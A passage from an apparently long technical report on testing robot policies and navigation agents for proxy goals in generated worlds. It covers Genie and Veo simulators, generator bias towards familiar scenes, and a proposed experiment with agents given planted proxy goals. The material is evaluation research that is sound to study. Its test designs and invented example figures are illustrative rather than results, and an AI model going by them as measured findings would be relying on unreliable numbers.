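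A reference agent is a useful comparison only if it faces the same town as the tested agent. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) applies this principle to motion planning by comparing a planner with a reference planner under the same attack, which removes some of the effect of a scene's difficulty. Two agents can start from identical positions in a programmed maze, but a generator that creates the town as an agent moves may show the reference agent a post office that the tested agent never sees.

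A bad edit is also harder to repair when the test world is generated from a prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' simulator, an edit might break the instruction by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to. A program then shifts the objects by the smallest distance that makes the instruction true again. A prompt has no coordinates to adjust, so the tester would have to generate another town and check it.

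The runs would take considerable but not prohibitive time. At about a minute per run, testing 1,000 towns with four runs each by the agent and a reference would take about 8,000 minutes, or five and a half days if done one after another. It would be harder to check automatically that the post office was present, reachable and correctly scored in every run.

A tester could therefore already use prompts instead of the editor to propose varied towns, but the regret measured in those towns is not yet reliable enough to guide a search without supervision. A programmed simulator is the better place to search when one exists. Without one, a tester could search with prompts for suspicious towns, inspect the recordings by hand, and then test any suspected proxy in new towns with matched controls.

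## How does a world generator build a test world, and do the results match reality?

Testers can build a generated test world in two main ways. For an agent that walks through a town, a promptable world generator can invent the whole town from a description. For a robot arm, the tester can photograph a real table, edit the picture, and use an action-conditioned video model to predict what the robot's cameras would show next. The best evidence on whether the results match reality comes from edited photographs, because researchers can recreate the edited scene on a real table and run the robot there, while an invented town has no real counterpart to compare with.

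### Changing a world while the agent walks

Once the tester has described the town, Genie 3 generates 24 frames of it a second. Each frame depends on the description, the agent's movements and the earlier frames, so small errors tend to accumulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that these worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and that visual memory goes back up to a minute. The clock tower may therefore have changed if the agent returns to it after a longer absence.

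The tester can also change the world during the run by typing a new prompt. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call these changes *promptable world events* and give different weather and new objects or characters as examples. They suggest using such events to create "what if" scenarios, so that agents can learn to handle the unexpected.

A tester could use the same feature to test an agent's goal. Suppose an agent is walking towards a post office with a red door, and the tester prompts the generator to add a nearer kiosk that also has a red door. An agent that seeks red doors should turn towards the kiosk, while one that seeks the post office should keep going. The agent might also turn just because something has suddenly appeared, so the tester needs control runs in which the new kiosk has a grey door.

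Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Developers gained access on 19 November through an interface that lets their own programs use it, and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) advertises real-time controls. The developer's stated limits for both versions affect how a goal test should be designed:

| Limit | Genie 3 | Genie 4 | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
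| Length of a run | A few minutes | About a minute | Start the agent close to where the routes to the two goals divide |
| Agent's own actions | Restricted range | Not listed as a limit | Test where the agent goes, not how it handles things |
| Consistency | Errors accumulate | Drift is more noticeable after several complex prompts | Make only one change per run |
| Written text | Often legible only if the initial description includes it | The same | Put the wording of the post office sign in the first prompt |
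| Real places | Not perfectly accurate | Not perfectly accurate | Avoid treating the world as a copy of a real town |
| Other characters | Interactions are hard to simulate | The same | Keep the streets empty |

Genie 3 isn't given the agent's goal and simulates only the results of the agent's actions. In Genie 4, other Gemini models interpret the prompts and plan events, so it seems wise to keep the agent's task out of the prompt. If the prompt mentions a visitor looking for the post office, the system might draw a street that leads there.

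Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 with robots. In its example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. If the captions determine what the robot does, the video only illustrates the plan, so it can't show which object a particular policy would reach for. Testing a policy's goal requires generating the video from the policy's own movements.

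Google DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA 2 chooses its own actions, using images of the screen to decide which keys to press and how to move the mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) gives quantitative results for two games not used in training: the Viking survival game ASKA, and Minecraft, where the test consisted of 50 tasks with 15 starting configurations each. The team also ran the agent in photorealistic natural and urban worlds from Genie 3, but assessed those runs only qualitatively. One likely reason is that a game's program can record whether the player has collected some wood, while a generated world has no such record. The agent's performance in the Genie 3 worlds therefore can't be compared with its success rates elsewhere.

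### From a photograph to a moving robot

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, built their test worlds from photographs and compared the results with a real two-armed robot. In one of their scenes, the robot has to pick up a banana, pass it from one hand to the other and put it in a bowl. They tested the policy with an unfamiliar object as follows:

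1. They took an image from the robot's overhead camera and had an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, add a pink brush. They also changed the instruction to name the brush instead of the banana.
2. A version of Google's video model Veo 2 used the edited image to draw what the other three cameras would see, one at the side and one on each wrist.
3. The policy received all four views and the instruction, and returned its movements for about the next second.
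4. Another version of Veo 2, trained further on robot videos, received the current views and those movements, and predicted the next views.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 until the video was eight seconds long. Then a person marked the run as a success or a failure.

The policy receives each new prediction, so it can react to what happens, whereas StressDream uses fixed sequences of actions. If the arm pushes the brush aside, the policy can correct its next movement, provided the video model predicted the push correctly.

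The test can go wrong as early as the image-editing step. *SparseWAM* (2026), which edits street photographs to study self-driving cars, warns that an edit can fail silently, for example by leaving an object partly visible or changing the layout of the road. Two people therefore checked every edited image to confirm that the requested change was complete, that the road, the other road users and the camera's viewpoint were unchanged, and that there were no noticeable flaws. Keeping everything else the same is especially important in a goal test. If the editor adds the brush but also moves the banana, the tester can't tell which change the arm responded to.

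### How closely the predictions matched real robots

Choromanski and colleagues first tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model in familiar scenes, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They reworded, misspelt or translated some instructions, and made others more or less specific. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones.

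They then edited the scenes in four ways:

- adding a red, green or blue cloth as a new background
- adding a small soft toy, about 3 to 4 inches in size
- adding a large soft toy, about 10 to 12 inches in size
- adding an unfamiliar object and telling the robot to handle it, such as the brush, a toy jeep or a teacup

To check the predictions, the researchers gathered the same kinds of cloths, toys and other objects, recreated the edited scenes as closely as they could on real tables, and ran five of the policies there. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including those in the familiar scenes.

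For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, they measured how well the video model predicted the effect of each kind of change. One of their measures, the *mean maximum rank violation*, looks for pairs that the video model puts in the wrong order. If *R*ᵢ is the real success rate under change *i* and there are *n* kinds of change, the measure is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ max |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

where the maximum covers every change *j* that the video model ranks on the wrong side of *i*, and is zero if there are none. A reversal therefore counts for more if the real success rates are far apart. The other measure, the *Pearson correlation*, is 1 if the predicted and real rates lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship.

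An invented example shows what the two measures capture:

| Change | Real success | Predicted success | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 80% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Large toy | 70% | 55% | 0.10 |
| New background | 50% | 30% | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 20% | 10% | 0 |

The predictions rank the two toys in the wrong order. The toys' real rates differ by 0.10, so the mean violation is 0.05. The correlation is 0.96, even though every prediction is 10 to 30 percentage points too low. Predictions that are too low can still score well on both measures if their order and spacing are about right.

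In the actual study, the mean violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. The video model correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. This is encouraging, but the study compared only four kinds of change, and with four points, two unrelated sets of numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time.

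The researchers also compared the five policies with one another under each kind of change. The predictions correlated strongly with the real results, especially for backgrounds and toys. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies had low success rates, so they were harder to rank. This is a drawback for testing goals, because the unfamiliar-object tests are the ones where the robot has to choose between a familiar object and the one it was asked for.

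### Why the predicted success rates were too low

The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones in both the familiar and the edited scenes. Choromanski and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but they describe two weaknesses that probably contributed. The video model has trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, so a simulated grasp may slip where a real one would hold. It also sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Errors like these could easily lower the predicted success rate, because one bad prediction can ruin the whole attempt.

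A tester can't add a fixed correction, because other video models make different errors. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model underestimated success when the robot's actions resembled the training data and overestimated it when they did not. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports that predictions are still too optimistic for failures that depend on contact.

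The other limits of the Veo study are its eight-second runs and its reliance on people to score the videos. Eight seconds may be enough to see which object an arm reaches for, but not whether it would later correct a mistake. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) has since automated scoring, combining a faster video model with a vision-language model that scores progress on the task. Its results correlated with real robot evaluations at 0.989, and the two rankings correlated at 0.970.

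### The brush and the banana

Choromanski and colleagues watched videos of their best policy with unfamiliar objects and found that in many failures, the policy steered towards a more familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. For example, when the instruction was to put the pink brush in the bowl, the arm approached the banana.

This behavior resembles that of the robot arm in Fang and colleagues' study, which took the tape when told to pick up the mustard. The arm that went for the banana may have learned the goal "get the banana" or a more general goal of handling familiar objects. It may also have repeated a habitual movement to the banana's location, or failed to connect the words "pink brush" with the new object. In the last case, it would have gone for the banana as a fallback because it lacked the skill to follow the instruction.

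Moving the banana, removing it, or replacing it with another familiar object would help separate these explanations. The study doesn't report such tests, so it doesn't establish which goal the policy had, if any.

The pattern also comes from generated videos. The real robot had low success rates with unfamiliar objects too, which fits the same explanation but doesn't show that the arm went for the familiar object. Confirming this would require recording what the arm approached in each real run.

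The study's safety tests did compare particular behaviours in generated videos and in reality. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers recreated these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A generated video can therefore reveal a specific mistake that a real robot will make. But these are selected examples, and the study doesn't report what share of the mistakes in the videos failed to occur in reality.

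### Predicting success is different from identifying a goal

According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers use measures such as the Pearson correlation and the mean maximum rank violation to judge how accurately a video model evaluates policies. Both compare success rates, so neither shows what the robot was trying to do when it failed.

For example, suppose an arm picks up the brush in four out of ten generated runs and four out of ten real ones. In the other six generated runs, the arm grasps the banana instead. In the real runs, it reaches for the brush every time but drops it six times. The success rates match, but a tester who relied on the generated videos would wrongly conclude that the arm prefers bananas.

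To validate a goal test, researchers should compare where the arm went in matched pairs of generated and real runs. They should report agreement separately for real runs in which the arm went to the brush and those in which it went to the banana. If the real arm goes to the banana 90% of the time, a video model that always shows it going there will match 90% of real runs overall but none of the runs in which the arm went to the brush.

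Identifying a goal may be easier than predicting success because an arm's movement usually reveals its target before it touches anything. A tester may therefore not need the video model to simulate the grasp correctly. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model reproduced arm movements well but had difficulty with realistic object interactions. A tester could record the first object that the gripper clearly approaches and ignore what happens afterwards.

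Simulating a goal test may be harder in another respect. *AnyGoal* (2026) found that learned simulators had difficulty predicting behaviour that served a new goal, even though the behaviour recombined familiar situations and actions. The paper argues that simulators need to learn what each action does rather than rely on shortcuts based on how the agents in their training data behaved. For example, if every arm that came near a banana in the training videos picked it up, a video model might show the next arm picking it up too, even if the policy's movements would carry the arm past. Goal tests are vulnerable to this error because they deliberately create situations in which the agent may do something unusual.

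A tester can avoid the video model entirely by looking only at the policy's immediate response to an edited image. *PerturBot* (2026) does this with pairs of edits. Some edits should change the robot's movement by a known amount, and others should leave it the same. Let *S* be the share of the required change that the policy makes, and *R* its response to edits that it should ignore, both limited to values from 0 to 1. The score is

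2*S*(1 − *R*) / (*S* + 1 − *R*).

A policy with *S* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.3 scores 0.75. A policy that ignores the image has *R* = 0 but also *S* = 0, so it scores zero. This method can show that a policy responds to the wrong feature, and simulated contact and drifting objects can't affect the result. But it can't show whether the arm would keep pursuing that feature if the feature moved, so it can't distinguish a proxy goal from a habitual movement.

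### Planting a proxy to check the test

The most direct test of whether generated worlds reveal proxy goals would be to train agents with known proxy goals and see whether testers can find them. No published experiment appears to have done this in generated interactive worlds.

In the closest study to this approach, *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) worked with still images. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's usual points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for each step in which the ghosts didn't kill it. They then used a generator to alter images of the game as little as possible, aiming to make the agent choose a different move. If an agent avoids a corner with a pill in it, but heads there once the generator has removed a nearby ghost, it was probably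 avoiding the ghost.

Participants saw five situations for each agent and were asked to pick the object that mattered most to it. Those who also saw the altered images averaged 1.65 points out of 3, compared with 0.8 for those who saw only the originals. The altered images helped even though they produced the intended move only 46% to 59% of the time. However, they did not help participants choose the better agent for a given task. Every agent had a strong focus on one kind of object, so the study couldn't show how often people would see such a focus in an agent that had none.

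Researchers have run similar checks on image classifiers. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) paired the correct digit with a misleading one. The method ranked these two digits highest among about 1,000 candidate features and scored the rest zero. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) varied how biased a diagnostic model's training data was. The generated X-rays showed that the model relied on a shortcut, which ordinary accuracy scores don't detect when the test images have the same bias.

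An experiment with agents could follow the same logic:

1. Train 40 agents to seek red doors and 40 to seek post offices, using a programmed simulator in which the two are often apart.
2. Test every agent in new programmed towns, and keep only those that reliably pursue the planted goal and can still find their way around. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets similar conditions for language models with planted behaviours.
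3. Give the agents to testers who don't know which is which. Before seeing any runs, the testers write prompts for the test worlds and control worlds, and decide what result will count as evidence of the red-door goal.
4. Run the agents in the generated worlds and compare the testers' conclusions with the planted goals.

The results give two numbers:

hit rate = red-door agents identified as such / all red-door agents
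false-alarm rate = post-office agents identified as red-door agents / all post-office agents.

The rule that the testers choose affects both. Suppose that a red-door agent reaches the red door in 80% of generated worlds, a post-office agent ends up there by accident in 10%, and each agent has five independent runs:

| Rule for identifying a red-door agent | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
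| At least 2 of 5 runs end at the red door | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% |

This calculation can't replace the experiment, because the generator may make the same mistake in every run. If it draws post offices that the agents don't recognise, a post-office agent might end up at the red door half the time. The false-alarm rate of the middle rule would then rise from 0.9% to 50%. The generator may also fail to render an unusual combination such as a green-doored post office. Researchers should count a red-door agent as missed if the generator can't produce a valid world to test it. They should also report the *prompt compliance rate*, the share of generated worlds that contain the arrangement described in the prompt.

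Suppose the testers identify 34 of the 40 red-door agents and wrongly flag 6 of the 40 post-office agents. The false-alarm rate is 15%, and the hit rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 93%. More runs of the same agents wouldn't narrow this interval much, because it depends mainly on the number of agents.

Those rates would make the test useful for screening but not for a final judgement. If 10% of agents in practice seek red doors, the test would correctly flag 85 of every 1,000 agents and wrongly flag 135. Only 39% of the flagged agents would actually have the proxy goal, so each would need further tests.

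The experiment should include proxies of different kinds and strengths. A generator might render coloured doors reliably and clock towers badly, so a hit rate for doors may not apply to towers. An agent with a weak preference for red doors will also be harder to detect than one that pursues nothing else.

The experiment should include some agents that learned their proxies by accident, since a deliberately planted goal may be unusually clear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues already have maze agents of this kind. Their measurements suggest that the agents stayed capable of pursuing the proxy in levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. But those agents see a simple grid, and the experiment would need agents that can use camera images.

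The Veo study already has most of the tools needed for robot arms, including the image editor, the video model and the method for recreating edited scenes on a real table. Researchers would need to train some policies to take the banana regardless of the instruction and others to take the object the instruction names. They would then need to confirm the difference on the real robot and record which object the arm approaches under each policy in the generated videos.

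## Which suspected goals does the generator's bias leave untestable?

A tester can compare two possible goals in generated worlds only if some prompt makes the generator produce a world where the goals lead to different places. Let *c*(*q*) be the prompt compliance rate of the worlds made from prompt *q*. The condition for testability is then

*c*(*q*) > 0 for at least one prompt *q* that asks for the two goals apart.

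If *c*(*q*) is zero for every such prompt, both goals predict the same walk in every town the tester can produce, so more runs won't help. In Amin and Singh's terms, the ambiguity is experimental, because some world would resolve it, but this tester can't build that world. In practice, the rate has to be well above zero to tell the goals apart.

The difficulty is greater if the same generator also made the training worlds. If it almost never draws a post office without a red door, the training towns may contain too few exceptions to correct an agent that heads for red doors instead of post offices. The features that a generator most consistently draws together are therefore both the most likely proxies and the hardest to separate in a test. A programmed simulator doesn't have this problem, because a designer can easily recolour a door no matter how often it was red in training.

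### What reverted doors do to the evidence

Suppose again that an agent reaches its own goal in 90% of runs and ends up at each of two other places in 5%. The prompt specifies a post office with a green door, a bakery with a red door and a clock tower somewhere else. If every generated town matches the prompt, a visit to the post office favours "post office" over "red door" as the goal by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 to 1.

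Now suppose that only 40% of the towns comply, and that in the other 60% the generator puts the red door back on the post office. In those towns, an agent that seeks red doors goes to the post office too:

P(visit, if it seeks the post office) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.90
P(visit, if it seeks the red door) = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.56
ratio = 0.90 / 0.56 = 1.6.

The visit now favours the post office by only 1.6 to 1. After two visits the odds are 2.6 to 1, but a tester who assumed full compliance would put them at 324 to 1.

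A visit to the bakery is still fairly good evidence of the proxy. An agent that seeks red doors goes there with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, and one that seeks the post office with a probability of 0.05, a ratio of 7.8 to 1. So reverted doors mostly hide proxies, and rarely make an agent that seeks the post office look like it seeks red doors.

For any compliance rate *c*, the ratio is 0.9 / (0.9 − 0.85*c*) for a visit to the post office and 1 + 17*c* for a visit to the bakery:

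| Towns that comply | Post office visit favours "post office" by | Post office visits needed for odds of 99 to 1 | Bakery visit favours "red door" by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 to 1 | 2 | 18 to 1 |
| 90% | 6.7 to 1 | 3 | 16.3 to 1 |
| 80% | 4.1 to 1 | 4 | 14.6 to 1 |
| 60% | 2.3 to 1 | 6 | 11.2 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.6 to 1 | 10 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 to 1 | 22 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | No number is enough | 1 to 1 |

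The third column assumes equal starting odds, a new town for each run and a tester who knows the compliance rate. Even a 10% failure rate removes more than half the value of a visit to the post office.

### Still images that break the usual pattern

The most detailed measurements of this bias come from still images. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image generators on CF-World, a set of 1,092 groups of three prompts. Each group has an ordinary prompt, one that changes a rule of the world and states what the picture should show, and one that changes the rule but leaves the generator to work out the result. Two vision-language models, which take images and text as input, scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

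Every generator scored lower on the prompts with changed rules. These are the ranges of average scores from one of the two judges:

| Prompt | Ten open models | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.74–0.88 | 0.91–0.95 |
| Changed rule, result stated | 0.29–0.44 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Changed rule, result not stated | 0.16–0.30 | 0.50–0.59 |

The scoring rule accounts for part of the drop. If a generator scored below 0.5 on the ordinary prompt in a group, it automatically got zero on the other two. The rule also widens the gap between open and closed models, because the open models did worse on ordinary prompts. Given the pattern, a tester should still describe the green door itself rather than a rule from which the generator would have to infer it.

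Asking a generator to change a law of nature is also a much bigger request than asking it to change a door. The study's test on 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together is a better guide for goal tests. The ten open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. Each model did worse on the rare pairs, but only by 0.07 to 0.15. By contrast, when Lei and colleagues tested rules with simple symbols, no model scored above 0.61 even on the ordinary rules. Generators seem to be much better at rearranging familiar things than at changing how a world works. We already had another reason to prefer rearranging, which is that an agent's past behaviour is then better evidence about its choices.

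The researchers then tried describing an object or attribute instead of naming it, in case the name itself was triggering the usual picture. This raised every open model's score on the prompts with stated results by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest gain for FLUX.2-dev, from 0.42 to 0.51. So the wording explains only a little of the problem. Describing the object also has a drawback in a goal test. The prompt "a brick building where people queue with parcels" may produce the green door more often, but the agent may not recognise the building as a post office.

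### How a video slides back to the common scene

Video generators have a similar bias. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, wrote 400 prompts for unusual but drawable scenes, such as a snowy beach. A vision-language model classified 47% of videos from Mochi, 38% from HunyuanVideo and 52% from CogVideoX as showing the common version of the scene instead.

These generators start with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. *Guidance* then exaggerates the difference, to make the video match the prompt more closely:

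*g* = *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt), where *w* > 1.

But most beaches in the training videos presumably have no snow, so the prediction for "a snowy beach" may already be biased towards a beach without snow. Increasing *w* also amplifies that bias.

The correction, *Default Completion Repulsion*, estimates the lean and removes it:

1. A language model rewrites the prompt as its most common counterpart, here a tropical beach.
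2. At each step, the generator also predicts the noise for this common prompt. The same formula, with a smaller multiplier, gives a second guidance direction, *h*.
3. The difference *a* = *h* − *g* points from the requested scene towards the common one.
4. If *g* partly points along *a*, the method subtracts that part: *g*\* = *g* − *λa*, where *λ* = *s* × max(*a*·*g*, 0) / (*a*·*a*). The strength *s* rises from 0 to 1 over the middle 60% of the steps and is zero otherwise, so the overall layout can form first.

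Suppose, as a made-up example, that each vector has two numbers, the first for the pull towards a bare beach and the second for the pull towards snow. If *g* = (2, 1) and *h* = (3, 0), then *a* = (1, −1), *a*·*g* = 1 and *a*·*a* = 2. At full strength, *λ* = 0.5 and *g*\* = (1.5, 1.5), so the pull towards snow is now as strong as the pull towards a bare beach.

On Mochi, the correction reduced the collapse rate from 47% to 31%. The gains differ greatly between kinds of request, each with 50 prompts:

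| Unusual feature | Example | Mochi | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material or state | Melting ice sculpture in a snowy field | 72% | 18% |
| Attribute | Glowing clay pot | 58% | 40% |
| Environment | Snowy beach | 48% | 36% |
| Time | Rainbow at night | 46% | 40% |
| Crowding | Quiet subway platform at rush hour | 44% | 32% |
| Object's location | Lighthouse in a meadow | 42% | 28% |
| Size | Tiny bench on a coin | 36% | 28% |
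| Setting | Library on a beach | 32% | 26% |

The improvement for unusual times amounts to three videos. The same family of language models wrote the common prompts and judged the results, and Kang and Zwicker have not yet checked the scores against human judgments.

A simpler method is to give the generator a negative prompt, which tells it what to leave out. Using the common scene as Mochi's negative prompt reduced the collapse rate only to 44%, and the average score for showing both requested features fell from 3.8 to 3.0 out of 5. Some videos were nearly black because the method suppressed everything the two scenes shared.

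The correction can do similar damage. The researchers generated new videos for the 124 prompts that had failed even with the correction, and 72 failed again. In 21 of the 72, the correction had removed content that the requested and common scenes shared. In a town, for example, it could remove the post office along with its red door. In 42 of the 72, the video showed something other than the common scene the language model had predicted, so pushing a generator away from its default doesn't guarantee that it will produce the requested scene. The method also changes the calculation inside each step, so a tester who can only send prompts to a generator can't use it.

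### Colours are easier to change than positions

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, needed pictures that contradict what a vision-language model has learned to expect. They had Google's Gemini edit ordinary pictures, changing one property and keeping the rest. Two people then labelled each picture without knowing what the edit was supposed to show. The researchers kept a picture only if both people chose the intended label and found no serious flaws. They accepted 510 of 936 edits, or 54.5%:

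| Property changed | Example | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a traffic sign | Diamond-shaped stop sign | 120 of 133 | 90% |
| Colour of an animal | Green flamingo | 120 of 135 | 89% |
| Direction an object faces | Object pointing up or down | 80 of 158 | 51% |
| Position of one object relative to another | Objects in an unusual arrangement | 80 of 208 | 38% |
| Number of legs | Three-legged peacock | 110 of 302 | 36% |

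Some rejected pictures were blurred or ambiguous, so bias towards the familiar explains only part of these failures. Still, the differences are large enough to guide a tester. A suspicion about the colour of a door is probably testable, but one about the clock tower may take two or three attempts for each usable picture, because the generator has to move the tower away from the building it usually stands beside.

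Attributes were among the harder requests for Mochi, but those prompts asked for things like glowing clay, and Mochi had to generate the whole scene from text. Gemini started from a finished picture and only had to recolour part of it.

### What interactive generators do with ordinary requests

These results may not carry over to worlds that an agent can walk through. An interactive generator has to respond to movement and keep a place consistent for a minute or more, and it may have learned from different training data. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) gives some reason to expect a similar bias, since it concludes that current interactive models still rely mainly on statistical correlations. But no published study appears to have measured how often these models produce an unusual arrangement on request.

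The closest direct tests used mostly ordinary scenes. *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 generators a starting picture and a description. One of its scores covers both whether visible things stay as described and whether things outside the first view, such as a river behind the camera, appear later. Genie 3 scored 61.1 out of 100, the best of the 11 generators controlled by camera movements or actions. Kling 3.0, the best video generator controlled by text, scored 89.0. These scores suggest that a bakery described as "around the corner" may never appear, though they don't measure how often generators follow a description. Generators would probably do worse on unusual requests.

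*WMEval* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) compared generators with nine scenes programmed in the game engine Unity. In a racing scene viewed from behind the car, Project Genie scored a perfect 1.00 for matching the description of the foreground objects and 0.76 for the surroundings. If this holds for towns, a generator is more likely to get a door right when the agent starts in front of it than to get the skyline right. Neither study tested Genie 4.

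A tester also needs a world that reacts. *WorldExam* (2026) reports that generators controlled by actions often leave objects and nearby characters unresponsive, while those controlled by language follow combined instructions less faithfully. A request for a green door, a red door and a tower in different places is a combined instruction, so the generators that accept such requests may follow them less faithfully.

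### Edits that change too much

A generator can also make the requested change but alter something else, such as moving the banana while adding a brush. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) reports that, in tests on faces and brain scans, editing methods based on text prompts often changed unrelated attributes as well. To correct this, it adds a network that learns how the attributes affect one another. The network needs training pictures with labelled attributes and a known diagram of which attribute causes which, and nobody has such a diagram for everything in a town.

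Still, the diagram suggests that a tester who wants to separate a cause from its effect should change the effect. In this framework, changing a cause also changes its effects, but not the reverse. Making a face older may also make it balder, for example, but making it balder doesn't make it older. Similarly, a building has a red door because it is a post office, so a tester should change the door. Turning the bakery into a post office would probably give it a red door too.

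Controls can reveal other side effects. Wang and colleagues had Gemini redraw their ordinary pictures too, so both sets had been through the same model. A tester can do the same by asking the editor to repaint the red door red. If this changes the agent's behavior, the editing itself is affecting it.

### Objects that change back

A generated town may match the prompt at first, then revert to more typical features while the agent is walking. In Hu and colleagues' billiards scene, Project Genie scored 76.2% for keeping a character's appearance consistent during small camera movements but 29.8% during a full turn. In a scene with a rolling ball, the figures were 99.9% and 84.9%. These scores measure how much the character changed, not what it changed into. A generator that has to redraw a door from scratch will probably use the usual colour, but this is a guess.

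Reversion seems to be rare while an object stays in view. Of the 72 corrected videos that still failed, Kang and Zwicker found only one that showed the unusual feature for just part of the clip. The risk to a goal test therefore arises mainly when the agent turns away or takes a detour. If the agent looks away from a green door and finds a red one when it looks back, its walk to the post office is no longer evidence against the proxy. The tester should record the door's colour each time the agent sees it and give most weight to the colour in view when the agent chose its route.

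### Features that no prompt names

If no prompt mentions the envelope sign, a generator may keep putting it on the post office. The compliance rate won't show this, because the town still contains everything the prompt asked for.

Before testing the agent, a tester can find such features by generating a few hundred towns from plain prompts and listing what always appears together. If all 300 post offices have an envelope sign, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 1%. The tester can then request the sign on another building and measure how often the generator puts it there. If a feature never appears elsewhere, even on request, the tester lists the goal based on it as one that this generator can't separate from the intended goal.

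This only works for features that someone thinks of listing, and the maze agents that relied on the green part of the image show how easily people can miss one. However good the generator is, a tester who removes the red door, then the sign, then the counter and the parcels will at some point have a building that is no longer a post office. The agent's failure to go there would then not be evidence about its goal.

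### Checking worlds and discarding the failures

The obvious remedy is to inspect each town and keep only those that comply. How well this works depends on the checker. Suppose 400 of 1,000 towns comply, and human checkers accept 95% of the compliant towns and 2% of the reverted ones. They keep 380 compliant towns and 12 reverted ones, so 97% of the accepted towns comply. A visit to the post office then favours it as the agent's goal by about 12 to 1, instead of 1.6 to 1.

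An automatic checker may share the generator's bias. Wang and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 32B correctly identified the relative position of two objects in 83.2% of ordinary pictures but only 41.2% of pictures with unusual arrangements. Suppose a checker with these accuracies examined the same 1,000 towns and, in the worst case, accepted every ordinary arrangement it misread. It would accept 165 good towns and 101 bad ones, and reject 235 good ones. Only 62% of the accepted towns would comply, giving a ratio of 2.4 to 1.

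Showing the checker labelled examples makes it more accurate. With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy across all kinds of unusual picture rose by 15.1 percentage points, and a larger version's rose by 27.2. Their accuracy on relative position rose by only 5.2 and 12.3 points, so people should still check where things are. They should answer an open question, such as "What colour is the door?", without seeing the prompt.

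Discarding also fails when very few towns comply. If only 10 of 1,000 do, the careful human checkers above would accept 9 or 10 of them, along with about 20 that don't comply.

It is also safer to accept or reject each town before the agent moves, based on whether its opening view shows both doors. A generator that draws the town as the agent moves may never draw the bakery if the agent walks straight to the post office. A tester who discarded every run without a visible bakery would then mostly discard runs in which the agent went to the right place.

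### Photographs, second generators and programs

A tester can fix the opening view before the run by starting from an edited photograph, as in the Veo study of robot arms, and can repeat the edit until it is right. A colour change should rarely take more than two attempts. For a robot, it may be easier to move the objects on the real table and take a new photograph, which avoids editing errors. The video model can still change the scene after the run starts. A tester with a real table could also run the real robot, so the photograph is mainly useful when runs are dangerous or there are many policies to compare.

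A second generator helps if it fails on different requests from the first. If two generators each comply with 40% of requests, and their failures are unrelated, at least one will comply with 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If they fail on the same requests, the figure stays at 40%. Shared failures seem more likely, since all 14 image generators and all three video generators leaned towards the familiar, as would be expected if they learned from pictures of the same world. Lei and colleagues' results suggest that switching to a stronger generator would help more than adding another of similar quality. A second generator is most useful when the first one made the training worlds, because it may not repeat the first one's odder patterns, such as always putting a bench outside the post office. But it will draw everything else differently too, so the tester needs new control worlds to show that the agent can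 still find its way around.

The most reliable remedy is to have a program place the objects, if the tester is able to build the town that way. A program with a complete list of objects can also shuffle all of them, which would move the envelope sign even if no one suspected that the sign mattered.

One compromise is to program only the opening view and let a generator continue from it, as Hu and colleagues did with pictures from their Unity scenes. This puts the green door in the first frame, but their results for full turns show how much can change once the camera moves away. The other compromise is to use systems such as Marble and HY-World 2.0, which build a navigable 3D scene from text or images instead of predicting one frame after another. The scene's layout is fixed, so in principle a tester could generate the town once and repaint the doors by program, and they would stay that way.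 According to Hu and colleagues, these systems are mainly for exploring a scene and don't model how it responds to actions. They would therefore suit a test of where an agent walks better than a test of which object a robot arm picks up.

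## When an agent misses the goal in a generated world, is the agent or the simulation at fault?

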